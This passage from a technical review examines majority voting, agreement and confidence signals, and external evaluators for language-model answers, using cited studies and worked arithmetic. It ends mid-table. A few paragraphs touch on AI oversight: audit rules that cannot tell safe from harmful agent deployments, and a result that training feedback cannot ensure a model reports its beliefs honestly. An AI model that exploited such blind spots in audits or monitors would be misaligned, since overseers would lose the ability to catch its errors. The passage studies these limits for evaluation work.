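The last check in the table is a warning that conditions have changed. Suppose a shop changes its discount to apply only after the fourth purchase, but the model keeps applying it to every purchase. An evaluator with the new terms would start rejecting answers, and the falling pass rate would alert the operator. Agreement among the model's answers sometimes gives a warning too. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) explains that answers with good support in the training data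 tend to cluster, while guesses scatter. Agreement may therefore fall on an unfamiliar kind of question, but it may not fall when a familiar-looking question has one altered condition, because the old method still produces a neat answer.

On Agrawal and colleagues' altered school problems, the vote's accuracy was 11.5 points lower than on the originals when the alteration broke the usual method. When the method still worked but the answer changed, accuracy did not fall. The independent checker was more accurate than the vote by 8.4 points on the first kind of problem and 4.0 points on the second. The checker had helped to vet the altered problems, which inflates its results on them, but it had vetted both kinds.

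Tests before release can supply several of these checks at once. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant that had to pass a set of test conversations, which grew from 59 to 133. The gate set separate minimums for five measures, including the share of safety tests passed and the share of answers that cited a source when needed. Over 38 runs, it rejected two builds, both of which it would have released without the citation measure. But such tests reveal a recurring fault only if someone has included a question that triggers it, and they can't stop an individual wrong answer after release.

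### Two worlds with the same samples

The central argument for an external evaluator is that a model's samples and probabilities can be identical whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel has left the warehouse, and the model has no access to the warehouse's records. Four of its five sampled answers are "yes". The model, request and samples are the same whether the parcel has left or is still on the shelf, so a vote returns "yes" with 80% agreement even if that answer is wrong.

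No cleverer rule can escape this if it uses only the samples and the model's probabilities. Such a rule must behave the same way in both worlds, because everything it reads is the same. Suppose it returns "yes" with probability p, "no" with probability q and no answer with probability r, so that p + q + r = 1. It is wrong with probability q in world A and p in world B. The two error rates add up to 1 − r, so the larger is at least

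(1 − r)/2

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) proves this bound for audits of AI agents. A rule that declines to answer 20% of the time is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. The bound is zero only for a rule that never answers.

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to determine the true values of records, such as the state of a warehouse dispatch. The researchers chose each value at random from two possibilities. The model received three earlier reports that might be wrong, but not the source record. Nothing it had learned in training could reveal the true value, but a program with access to the source record could read it immediately.

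Drawing more samples doesn't help either. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a model that picks with equal probability among M options, exactly one of which is bad. With ten options, 90% of the samples are good on average. But the samples have the same distribution whichever option is bad, so a selector that sees only the samples can't identify the bad option, no matter how many are drawn.

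Even in arithmetic, a vote compares the sampled answers without doing the sum, so it can't rule out 26 as the duck-egg answer, although 26 could not possibly be correct. If "18" and "26" were swapped throughout the samples, the vote would return 26.

Disagreement between samples can still reveal an error. If two samples give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one must be wrong. Shi and colleagues say that disagreement alone can be enough to detect an error, but that judging which of several reports is more accurate can't, in general, be done from the outputs alone. A self-selecting system can therefore show that its samples contain an error, but it can't show that they are all correct.

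### Why self-selection still works so often

The two-worlds argument rules out a guarantee that self-selection is right, but it doesn't establish how often it is right. For many questions, the two worlds are far from equally common, which weakens the argument as a practical objection. A model trained on thousands of accurate texts about Scotland gives Edinburgh a high probability as the capital because it is the capital. Voting benefits from this link between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is how it raised accuracy on school problems by almost 18 points in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

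If an operator finds that answers with 80% agreement are right 95% of the time on a labelled test set, returning such answers may be reasonable. But the 95% figure comes from the labels, which are an outside source, and it applies to live requests only if they resemble the test questions. The parcel question doesn't resemble them, because training can't give the model a fact that changed this morning.

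An evaluator can be useful without being very accurate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a selector pairs of proposed software fixes, one good and one bad. Also showing it material from the surrounding code, while keeping the pool of fixes the same, raised its advantage over chance from 4 points to 9 and the share of the possible gain it recovered from 24% to 40%. Repeated comparisons can turn a small advantage like this into a reliable choice if their errors are independent.

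The same argument applies to external evaluators, because each also reads limited evidence. A registry lookup returns the same result for a harmless package and a malicious one. Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful, with identical audit records, and each of the nine audit rules they tried gave the same verdict on both deployments in every pair. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that outside feedback on a model's behaviour during training, even if it is always correct, cannot ensure that the model will report its beliefs honestly.

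An evaluator can reduce the number of worlds that look alike by bringing in evidence that differs between them. Monitoring after release does this by using real outcomes. When Behera and Payal added fresh reports of harm, their monitor separated the safe and harmful deployments in all 272 pairs after 20,000 attempted observations. In a harder series of simulations, with small differences, rare groups or missing reports, it met their standard in only 4 of 18 settings with that much data. An operator who relies on monitoring may therefore learn about a repeated error long after people have acted on it.

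### Is the model or the selector at fault?

Choi and Li accept that if a model is biased towards a particular hallucination, ModeX may "reinforce this consensus on error". They regard this as a systematic error of the model, not a direct limitation of their method. They are right that the error starts in the model, since ModeX doesn't create the wrong answers and a model without the bias would not have the problem.

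A selector can raise the error rate even though it doesn't create the errors. Suppose the correct answer is 18, but a model answers 26 with probability 80% and 18 with probability 20%. A single sample is wrong 80% of the time, while a majority vote over five samples is wrong 94% of the time. People use voting because the same arithmetic raises accuracy from 80% to 94% when the model's more likely answer is correct.

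An evaluator at the selection stage could also have stopped many such errors without any change to the model. Agrawal and colleagues used an independent checker that worked from the same samples as the majority vote. Across 2,918 cases, it corrected 148 wrong majority answers and made only four right ones wrong. It ran only when the samples disagreed, so it could not reject a wrong answer that all four samples shared.

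Distinguishing selection failures from coverage failures helps assign responsibility for errors. If the correct answer is 18, returning 26 from the samples 26, 26, 18, 26 and 26 is a selection failure, because the correct answer was available, while returning 26 from five samples of 26 is a coverage failure. Even in a coverage failure, an evaluator could have prevented the harm by returning nothing. Whoever chose to run the model without an evaluator therefore shares responsibility for the errors that a working evaluator would have stopped. An incident report should record both the error's origin and the missed chance to catch it.

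### When removing the evaluator loses nothing

Removing an external evaluator loses a check only if the evaluator would have worked. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. Three models had to approve each attempt, and none of the 12 reviews ended in unanimous approval. In 10 of them, one model returned an error or an unreadable reply, which the software recorded as a rejection, so the attempt would have been rejected whatever the proof contained. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the operator.

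The other two models gave real verdicts, and they disagreed in three reviews. In each, one model approved an attempt that claimed to settle the problem, and the other rejected it. If the more lenient model had been the only evaluator, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert has judged those attempts, so the disagreement doesn't show which model was right.

An auditor who wants to know what a system lost by dropping its evaluator, or would gain by adding one, should therefore test the evaluator on outputs whose quality is already known. The evaluator has to reject the bad outputs and accept the good ones. The three-model panel would easily have rejected the bad outputs, and only testing it on good ones would have exposed the fault.

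## When a vote settles on the wrong answer

A vote tends to settle on the answer the model gives most often, right or wrong, so whether drawing more samples helps depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Suppose a model gives the correct duck-egg answer, 18, with probability 40% and answers 26 the rest of the time. A vote over three samples is right if at least two of them end in 18, which has probability

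3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

Voting has lowered accuracy from 40% to 35.2%. With five samples it is 31.7%, and it approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

Now suppose the model still answers 18 with probability 40%, but its errors are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, each with probability 5%. The correct answer can win with well under half the votes, because the wrong answers rarely match each other. The table's figures are for software that breaks ties at random.

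| Samples | One wrong answer at 60% | Twelve wrong answers at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 48.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 65.1% |
| 101 | about 2% | over 97% |
| No limit | tends to 0% | tends to 100% |

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof of the last row. Vote shares settle near the model's probabilities, so the correct answer gets more votes than a less probable wrong answer and fewer than a more probable one.

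How quickly this happens depends on the gap g between the most probable answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if there are A possible answers, a vote over N samples returns the most probable one with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) · e^(−N·g²/2)

The second model has 13 possible answers and a gap of 0.35, which gives the 97% in the table. When the gap is small, a vote needs far more samples to settle. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a vote over 101 samples returns the more likely one only about 58% of the time, so two runs of the same vote would disagree almost half the time.

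### What a test score leaves out

Both models in the table score 40% on a single sample, so a builder can't tell from that score whether voting will help. Scoring a small vote as well is better, but the result can still be misleading.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out the case of two possible answers. Adding two samples can change the result only if the vote was one apart before. If q is the probability that a single sample is right, going from 2n + 1 samples to 2n + 3 changes the vote's accuracy by

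C(2n + 1, n + 1) · (q(1 − q))^(n+1) · (2q − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Only the last factor can be negative. On any one question, then, extra samples never hurt if q is above one half and never help if it is below.

A test set mixes both kinds of question. In one of Liu's examples, the model is right with probability 80% on three fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest. Accuracy is 60% with one sample and 63% with five, but with many more samples it falls back towards 60%. The model's chance of being right is closer to one half on the harder questions, so its accuracy on them keeps falling after its accuracy on the easier ones has stopped rising. Liu also plots five cases that all start at 75% accuracy, with curves that rise, fall, stay flat or change direction.

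Liu proves that J labelled samples per question can determine the accuracy of votes over at most J samples, no matter how many questions the test set contains. An operator who plans to vote over 32 samples should therefore test with at least 32 per question rather than extrapolate from five.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting over all 64 raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, voting raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions.

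Those percentages overstate the damage because they count every loss equally. A question the model answers correctly 2% of the time counts as harmed if voting lowers its accuracy to zero. But some losses were large, up to 47 percentage points. An operator whose users keep asking one of those questions would do better without the vote.

Scattered errors are common too. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 samples per problem on MATH-500 from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, and the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority.

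At least one of the 256 samples was correct for 88% of the problems. So on nearly half of all the problems, a correct answer was sampled but lost the vote, and more samples would not have changed that. Bay and Yearick advise stopping once the vote has settled, which they suggest takes roughly as many samples as the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. This is only a rough guide. On MATH-500, the median effective number was about 13, but the vote took about 64 samples to level off. A 51–49 split has an effective number of about two but takes thousands of samples to settle.

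### When votes go wrong together

The arithmetic so far treats the samples for a question as independent. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) adds a shared factor, such as a gap in training, that makes every sample in a given case more or less likely to be right. Within a case, the samples are still independent and equally likely to be right. Aksu counts the overall vote as right only if more than half of the samples are right. As the number of samples grows, the error rate approaches a floor equal to the share of cases in which each sample's probability of being right is below one half.

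The same model gives a measure of how much n votes are worth. Let γ be the correlation between two votes in the same case, which equals the variance of the probability across cases divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. The share of correct votes then varies as much as it would with

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent votes. At γ = 0.1, a thousand votes are worth 1,000/100.9, or about ten, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/γ.

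This effective sample size does not determine which answer wins. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time. The first is right with probability 40% on one question in eleven and 84% on the other ten. The second is right with probability 67% on half its questions and 93% on the rest. The correlation is 0.1 for both, so a thousand votes from either model have an effective sample size of about ten. But the first model has an error floor of 9%, while the second has none. To find the floor, an auditor needs the share of questions on which a wrong answer is the most likely one, and can't calculate that share from γ.

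In a system that samples one model, the shared factor seems to be mostly the question. Bay and Yearick found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 when they pooled Llama 3 samples across mathematics problems of different difficulty. For the 1B model, the correlation between separate sessions on the same problem was about 0.0007. Samples for one question therefore behave almost like independent draws, and the vote fails because the model tends to give the wrong answer to that question.

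The pooled correlation does matter for testing. Bay and Yearick calculate that 10,000 samples per problem provide about as much information on overall accuracy as two independent samples would, so the money is better spent on testing more problems.

Repeated grading by one model has the same weakness. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers, the correlations between a model's repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which makes ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A team that treats ten ratings from one judge as independent will greatly overstate its certainty.

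### Why wrong samples agree

Independent samples can agree on a wrong answer if the model tends to give that answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement this tendency explains. They ran each question several times, with 32 or 50 samples per run. For every run in which a wrong answer won, they used the model's other runs on that question to estimate how likely it was to give each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the agreement in the simulated and real runs.

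The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement for each of five open-weight models on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME.

The unexplained part may arise because the GPT-4.1 runs came from 53 people who wrote their own prompts, whereas each open-weight model answered under one fixed protocol. Different prompts could lead the same model to favour different wrong answers, in which case preferences estimated from one person's run would predict another's poorly. When Zhang and colleagues let the simulated preferences vary between runs, the simulation more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. The comparison therefore can't show that GPT-4.1 errs in a different way from the open-weight models. It also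 doesn't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

Bay and Yearick predict that varying the prompt or the temperature might weaken such a preference, but they have not yet tested this.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the two usually differ in training as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3, which can run with its reasoning mode on or off while its weights (learned parameters) stay the same.

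Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with and without reasoning, plus two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that don't. The paper counts each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, which makes eight models from six sets of weights. Each of the eight answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. The problems came from three mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten).

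The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose five of eight duck-egg samples are wrong, four with the final answer 26 and one with 14. The index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. If all five wrong answers were different, it would be zero. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

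| Problem set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. The multiple-choice figures are higher partly because each question has fewer possible wrong answers. With four options, errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones would already give an index of 0.333.

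The evidence is the consistent direction of the ten differences rather than the size of any one, since the individual differences are uncertain and four of the ten 95% intervals include zero. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten showing a rise would be about one in a thousand. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only two sets of weights.

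The two modes also get different problems wrong, which could distort the averages. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong samples in each mode. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median rise of 0.124, close to the original 0.133.

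The other models offer some support. Before seeing the results, Althoubi predicted that models would score above 0.45 on MATH-500 with reasoning and below 0.45 without it, and all eight did. The separation was less clear on the multiple-choice sets, where Gemma 3 sometimes scored higher than Olmo 3.

Althoubi also reports that the 32B model gave 334 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 542 with it off. This drop is weaker evidence of concentration, because a model that makes fewer errors usually gives fewer distinct answers.

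### Why total accuracy hid the change

Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. Althoubi measured the share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's usable samples were right. Across the ten comparisons, this share averaged 36.9% with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The improvement varied widely: the share fell from 78.7% to 13.9% for the 32B model on AIME, but only from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond.

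Reasoning leaves fewer problems on which the model is mostly wrong, but on those problems its wrong answers are more likely to match and win the vote. Because these effects oppose each other, the gain from voting shows neither clearly. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to an eight-sample vote raised the 8B model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The gain in percentage points was about three times as large with reasoning off, but voting removed just under a third of the errors in both modes.

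A more direct test is how often the vote finds the correct answer when only a minority of the samples contain it. The 8B model succeeded on 13.0% of these problems with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on, while the 32B model succeeded on 20.1% and 14.9%. More concentrated errors would produce this pattern, but few problems qualified, and Althoubi does not treat the result as confirmation.

These results are not a reason to turn reasoning off. On MATH-500, a single sample from the 8B model with reasoning on was right 94.8% of the time and used about 5,250 tokens, while a vote among eight samples with reasoning off was right 89.4% of the time and used about 9,600 tokens in total. But the errors that remain with reasoning on are more often repeated across samples, which matters to an operator who uses agreement between samples to detect errors.

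### Weighting votes by confidence

An obvious fix is to weight each vote by confidence, and Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this. Six each used one signal, such as the model's probability for its answer, the length of its output or how often it hedged. The seventh combined all six, using weights fitted on MATH-500. Testing the seven versions with eight models on five sets of problems gave 280 combinations.

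None of the alternatives beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, only five passed the 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

The main reason is that weighting rarely changed the result. It returned the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases and was right in 56.3% of the rest. Even if every change had been a correction, accuracy would have risen by only about 1.5 percentage points. With so few changes, the tests could easily have missed a small benefit, so they don't prove that weighting is useless. One of the six signals was agreement itself, which can't overturn a plain vote except perhaps in a tie, so the 40 combinations that used it had almost no chance of winning.

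Bahuguna's measurements suggest why a model's probabilities are a poor guide here. When a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer, the model still typically gave the sample's option letter more than 700 million times the probability of the next option. Across all questions, 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones passed a high confidence threshold, so confidence carried some information about which questions the model could answer. But Bahuguna found no detectable difference in confidence between right and wrong samples for the same question, and a weighted vote compares only those samples.

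The meaning of a signal can also change with the model's settings. In Althoubi's fitted combination for the 8B model, the probability of the answer had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. After accounting for the other five signals, higher confidence in an answer counted for it with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. The 32B model showed no reversal, since its weights were negative in both modes. Each weight comes from a single fit with no error estimate, so the reversal is not an established effect. Still, a builder who turns on reasoning should refit any confidence weights.

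Althoubi's results cover open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Each vote also used only eight samples, and the size of the effects may change with more. Althoubi did not test the self-certainty score that Kang and colleagues developed, or filtering, in which the software discards the least confident samples before it counts the rest. Filtering removes votes completely, so it could change more results than weighting did, for better or worse.

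## Whether agreement or confidence can warn of an error

Once a system has selected an answer, someone must decide whether to trust it, withhold it or send it to a reviewer. The usual method is a threshold rule, which releases an answer if its agreement or confidence signal reaches a set level and holds back the rest. Because this rule compares answers to different questions, a signal that is useless for weighting votes among answers to the same question might still be good at warning of errors.

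Researchers usually score such signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have lower uncertainty scores than right ones.

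Suppose a system answers five questions. The three right answers have agreement of 100%, 80% and 60%, and the two wrong ones have 80% and 40%. The right answer has higher agreement in four of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A rule that releases answers with at least 80% agreement would release three of the five, including one of the two errors. One third of the released answers would be wrong, and half of all the errors would get through. An operator needs both figures, which can't be calculated from the AUROC alone.

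### Errors with no disagreement to detect

Tan and colleagues tested warning signals separately on errors that vary between samples and on self-consistent errors, which they identified by drawing fifteen samples per question. For each of four models and two sets of quiz questions, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, each combining right answers with a different type of error.

One of the signals was semantic entropy. The software draws ten samples, groups the ones that mean the same thing and calculates

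−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. The result is zero if all ten mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Signal | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
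| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

The test's design partly explains why semantic entropy did so much worse. If fifteen samples all gave the same wrong answer, ten new ones usually will too, and their entropy will be zero. No right answer can score lower than that, so the best possible result is a tie, an AUROC of 0.5. If 8% of the right answers show some variation, the AUROC falls to 0.46. Average token probability and P(True) also became much weaker, which is more informative because neither measures agreement.

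A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. For the last row of the table, Tan and colleagues also fed each answer to a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, trained a probe on that model's activations and combined the two scores. When they trained the probes on one quiz set and tested them on the other, adding the second model still raised the AUROC on Llama's self-consistent SciQ errors from 0.729 to 0.829. The combined probe is an external evaluator because the labels and the second model's activations come from outside the model that generated the answers.

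Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. These counts depend on the sampling temperature, which was fairly low at 0.5. A higher temperature would probably have made some of the unanimous answers vary.

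The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may make errors harder to detect. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models, each a raw model and its assistant version. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The raw version of Qwen3-8B gave 1,935 confident answers, and 2.6% of them were wrong. The assistant version gave 6,908, and 25.6% were wrong. An operator who switched versions and kept the same threshold would have released answers with about ten times the error rate.

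When Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for each of the assistants' confident errors, 68.4% of the errors recurred identically in all ten. They report an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 for raw models and 0.51 for assistants, but they describe this sampling only for confident errors. If the AUROC covers the same errors, the assistants' value is near 0.5 mostly because the study selected errors that tend to repeat.

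### How often a high-agreement answer is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. They drew 50 samples per question in each run, using questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, agreement carried some information about whether the majority vote was correct. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

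A threshold rule would have made poor use of the agreement signal. On GPQA Diamond, the full-size GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% interval, 40% to 56%). Its error rate over all cases was about 52%, so withholding answers with less than 80% agreement would hardly have improved the ones users saw. These figures imply that about 71% of the model's errors would have passed the threshold.

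GPT-4.1 mini did better when prompted to reason step by step. 59% of cases then passed the threshold, and 28% of those were wrong, compared with 42% of cases overall. The full-size GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the mini version did but was no more accurate. High agreement therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed error rate, even within one family of models.

The course participants did not log which model versions they used or when, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions from April 2025, using 48 questions and 20 samples for each. The full-size model reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and the mini version on 63%, although both were right 48% of the time. This supports the finding that more agreement did not bring more accuracy. The gap in correlation, 0.35 against 0.41, was too small to confirm that agreement is a worse guide for the larger model.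 Ding also notes that some GPQA answer keys look wrong or ambiguous, which would make the models appear more confidently wrong than they were.

GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and its 48% is weak evidence of a current model's error rate. Ding ran a small check on three newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of the 48 questions. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. The check had too few questions to establish which model is best, and Ding could not control the temperature. But an operator who measured the rate for one of these models would have had little basis for assuming it applied to another.

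### Do newer models still repeat their errors?

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering its options, rather than only resampling the same prompt. For each kind of alteration, they compared the answer to the original question with the answers to three altered versions and calculated a consistency score between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens if a system accepts answers that score at least 0.8.

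| | Accepted | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |
| Error rate | 5.8% | 33.7% |

The odds of error were 8.2 times as high among the answers held back for inconsistency as among the accepted ones, so inconsistency was a strong warning. Holding those answers back lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60% of all the errors were among the accepted answers, because that group contained 90% of the answers, and inconsistency gave no warning of these errors.

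Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also report that a stricter threshold hardly helps, but this follows largely from their scoring. With four answers, the score for a multiple-choice question is 1 if all four match, 0.59 if three match, and 0.5 or less otherwise. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1 therefore accepts only unanimous answers. A system that compared more versions might catch some of the errors that passed.

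*MortarBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that process mortgage applications, offers weaker evidence that errors repeat. It asks each question with two different sets of documents. After failing a question with the first set, Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to fail it with the second as it was after passing, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. But chance errors on hard questions can produce the same pattern. A model that always gets five sixths of the questions right, and gets the rest right half the time at random, would be 11 times as likely to fail a question the second time if it had failed it the first time.

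Some errors of strong models vary between samples. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes the errors of leading models on the US law school admission test as deterministic, because the few errors on one 77-question test recurred in all five samples. But on a larger set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5's first sample got about 28 wrong, and a five-sample vote corrected 18 of them. Disagreement between samples could have warned of at least those 18 errors.

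### How a good AUROC hides repeated errors

Because AUROC is an average over pairs of answers, it can combine a high score on easily detected errors with a useless score on the others. Let s be the share of errors that are self-consistent. If the right answers are the same in both comparisons,

AUROC = (1 − s) · AUROC(varying errors) + s · AUROC(self-consistent errors)

Tan and colleagues' AUROC figures for semantic entropy are 0.882 on errors that are not self-consistent and 0.461 on errors that are. With these figures, the overall AUROC is 0.84 if a tenth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.80 if a fifth are. Many builders would accept a warning signal with an AUROC of 0.80, although it would give no useful warning of a fifth of the errors.

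A threshold then makes the released errors less representative of all the model's errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them self-consistent, and a threshold catches 60 of the 80 varying ones. The system releases the other 40 errors, and half of these are self-consistent, compared with a fifth of all the errors. A stricter threshold catches more of the varying errors, which moves the self-consistent share of released errors closer to 100%.

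AUROC also gives every error in the test set the same weight. In use, an error that repeats across samples will tend to repeat across customers who ask the same question, so one test error may represent hundreds of wrong answers. An error that appears in only some samples would reach only some of those customers.

A low AUROC can be misleading too, especially on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi points out that a model's lucky guesses look the same as its unlucky ones. Suppose a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest among options with a chance c of being right, which gives it an overall accuracy of a = K + (1 − K)c. Even a perfect signal can separate only the known answers from the guesses, so its AUROC is at most

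K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA Diamond. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 18% of the answers, and more than half of its right answers were guesses. Under that assumption, the highest possible AUROC was about 0.74, which makes the 0.605 that Althoubi measured for agreement look less bad. An auditor should not compare AUROCs from tests with different answer formats without adjusting for guessing.

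### What agreement is still good for

On average, answers with higher agreement are more likely to be right. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's data, the AUROC of agreement ranged from 0.61 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond to 0.85 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME. Althoubi found an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 for the entropy of the sampled answers across eight open-weight models. For the smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, a single AIME sample was right 16% of the time, while the vote was right in 59% of the runs with the highest agreement. If reviewers can read only a fifth of a system's answers, starting with those that have the lowest agreement is much better than choosing at random.

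Tasks with many steps show a similar pattern. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared how consistently AI agents acted when they repeated a task. On easy tasks, consistent behaviour was associated with accuracy 16.5 percentage points higher for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.8 points higher for GPT-5. On hard tasks, where an operator would most want a warning, the relationship reversed. Of 61 cases of consistent behaviour, the automatic scoring marked 52 as wrong, and the paper attributes about 70% of those to the agent committing to a wrong answer.

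Agreement is also a good guide to when to stop sampling. If the first ten samples all give 26, the next 40 will probably not change the vote, so the system can stop early whether or not 26 is correct. In a simulation on his stored samples, Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. This works because the software only has to predict the result of the full vote, and the early samples contain information about that result.

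Sending difficult questions to a more expensive model may not improve accuracy. Ding simulated a system that moved low-agreement questions to a larger version of GPT-4.1. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 40% for always using the mini version. Selecting questions by low agreement worked slightly better than selecting them at random, but the largest model was no better at the questions it received.

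### Using agreement or entropy as a gate

Voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA Diamond questions for the two small models that Bahuguna tested, even though it raised their average accuracy. A system that voted only on the questions where voting helps could therefore do better than one that always votes. Bahuguna tested whether a gate, a rule that sets how many samples to use for each question, could identify those questions without an answer key.

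The agreement gate drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least 75% of the samples agreed on it. Otherwise, it used a vote over 64 samples.

| Model | Accuracy, always voting over 64 | Accuracy, agreement gate | Average samples with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
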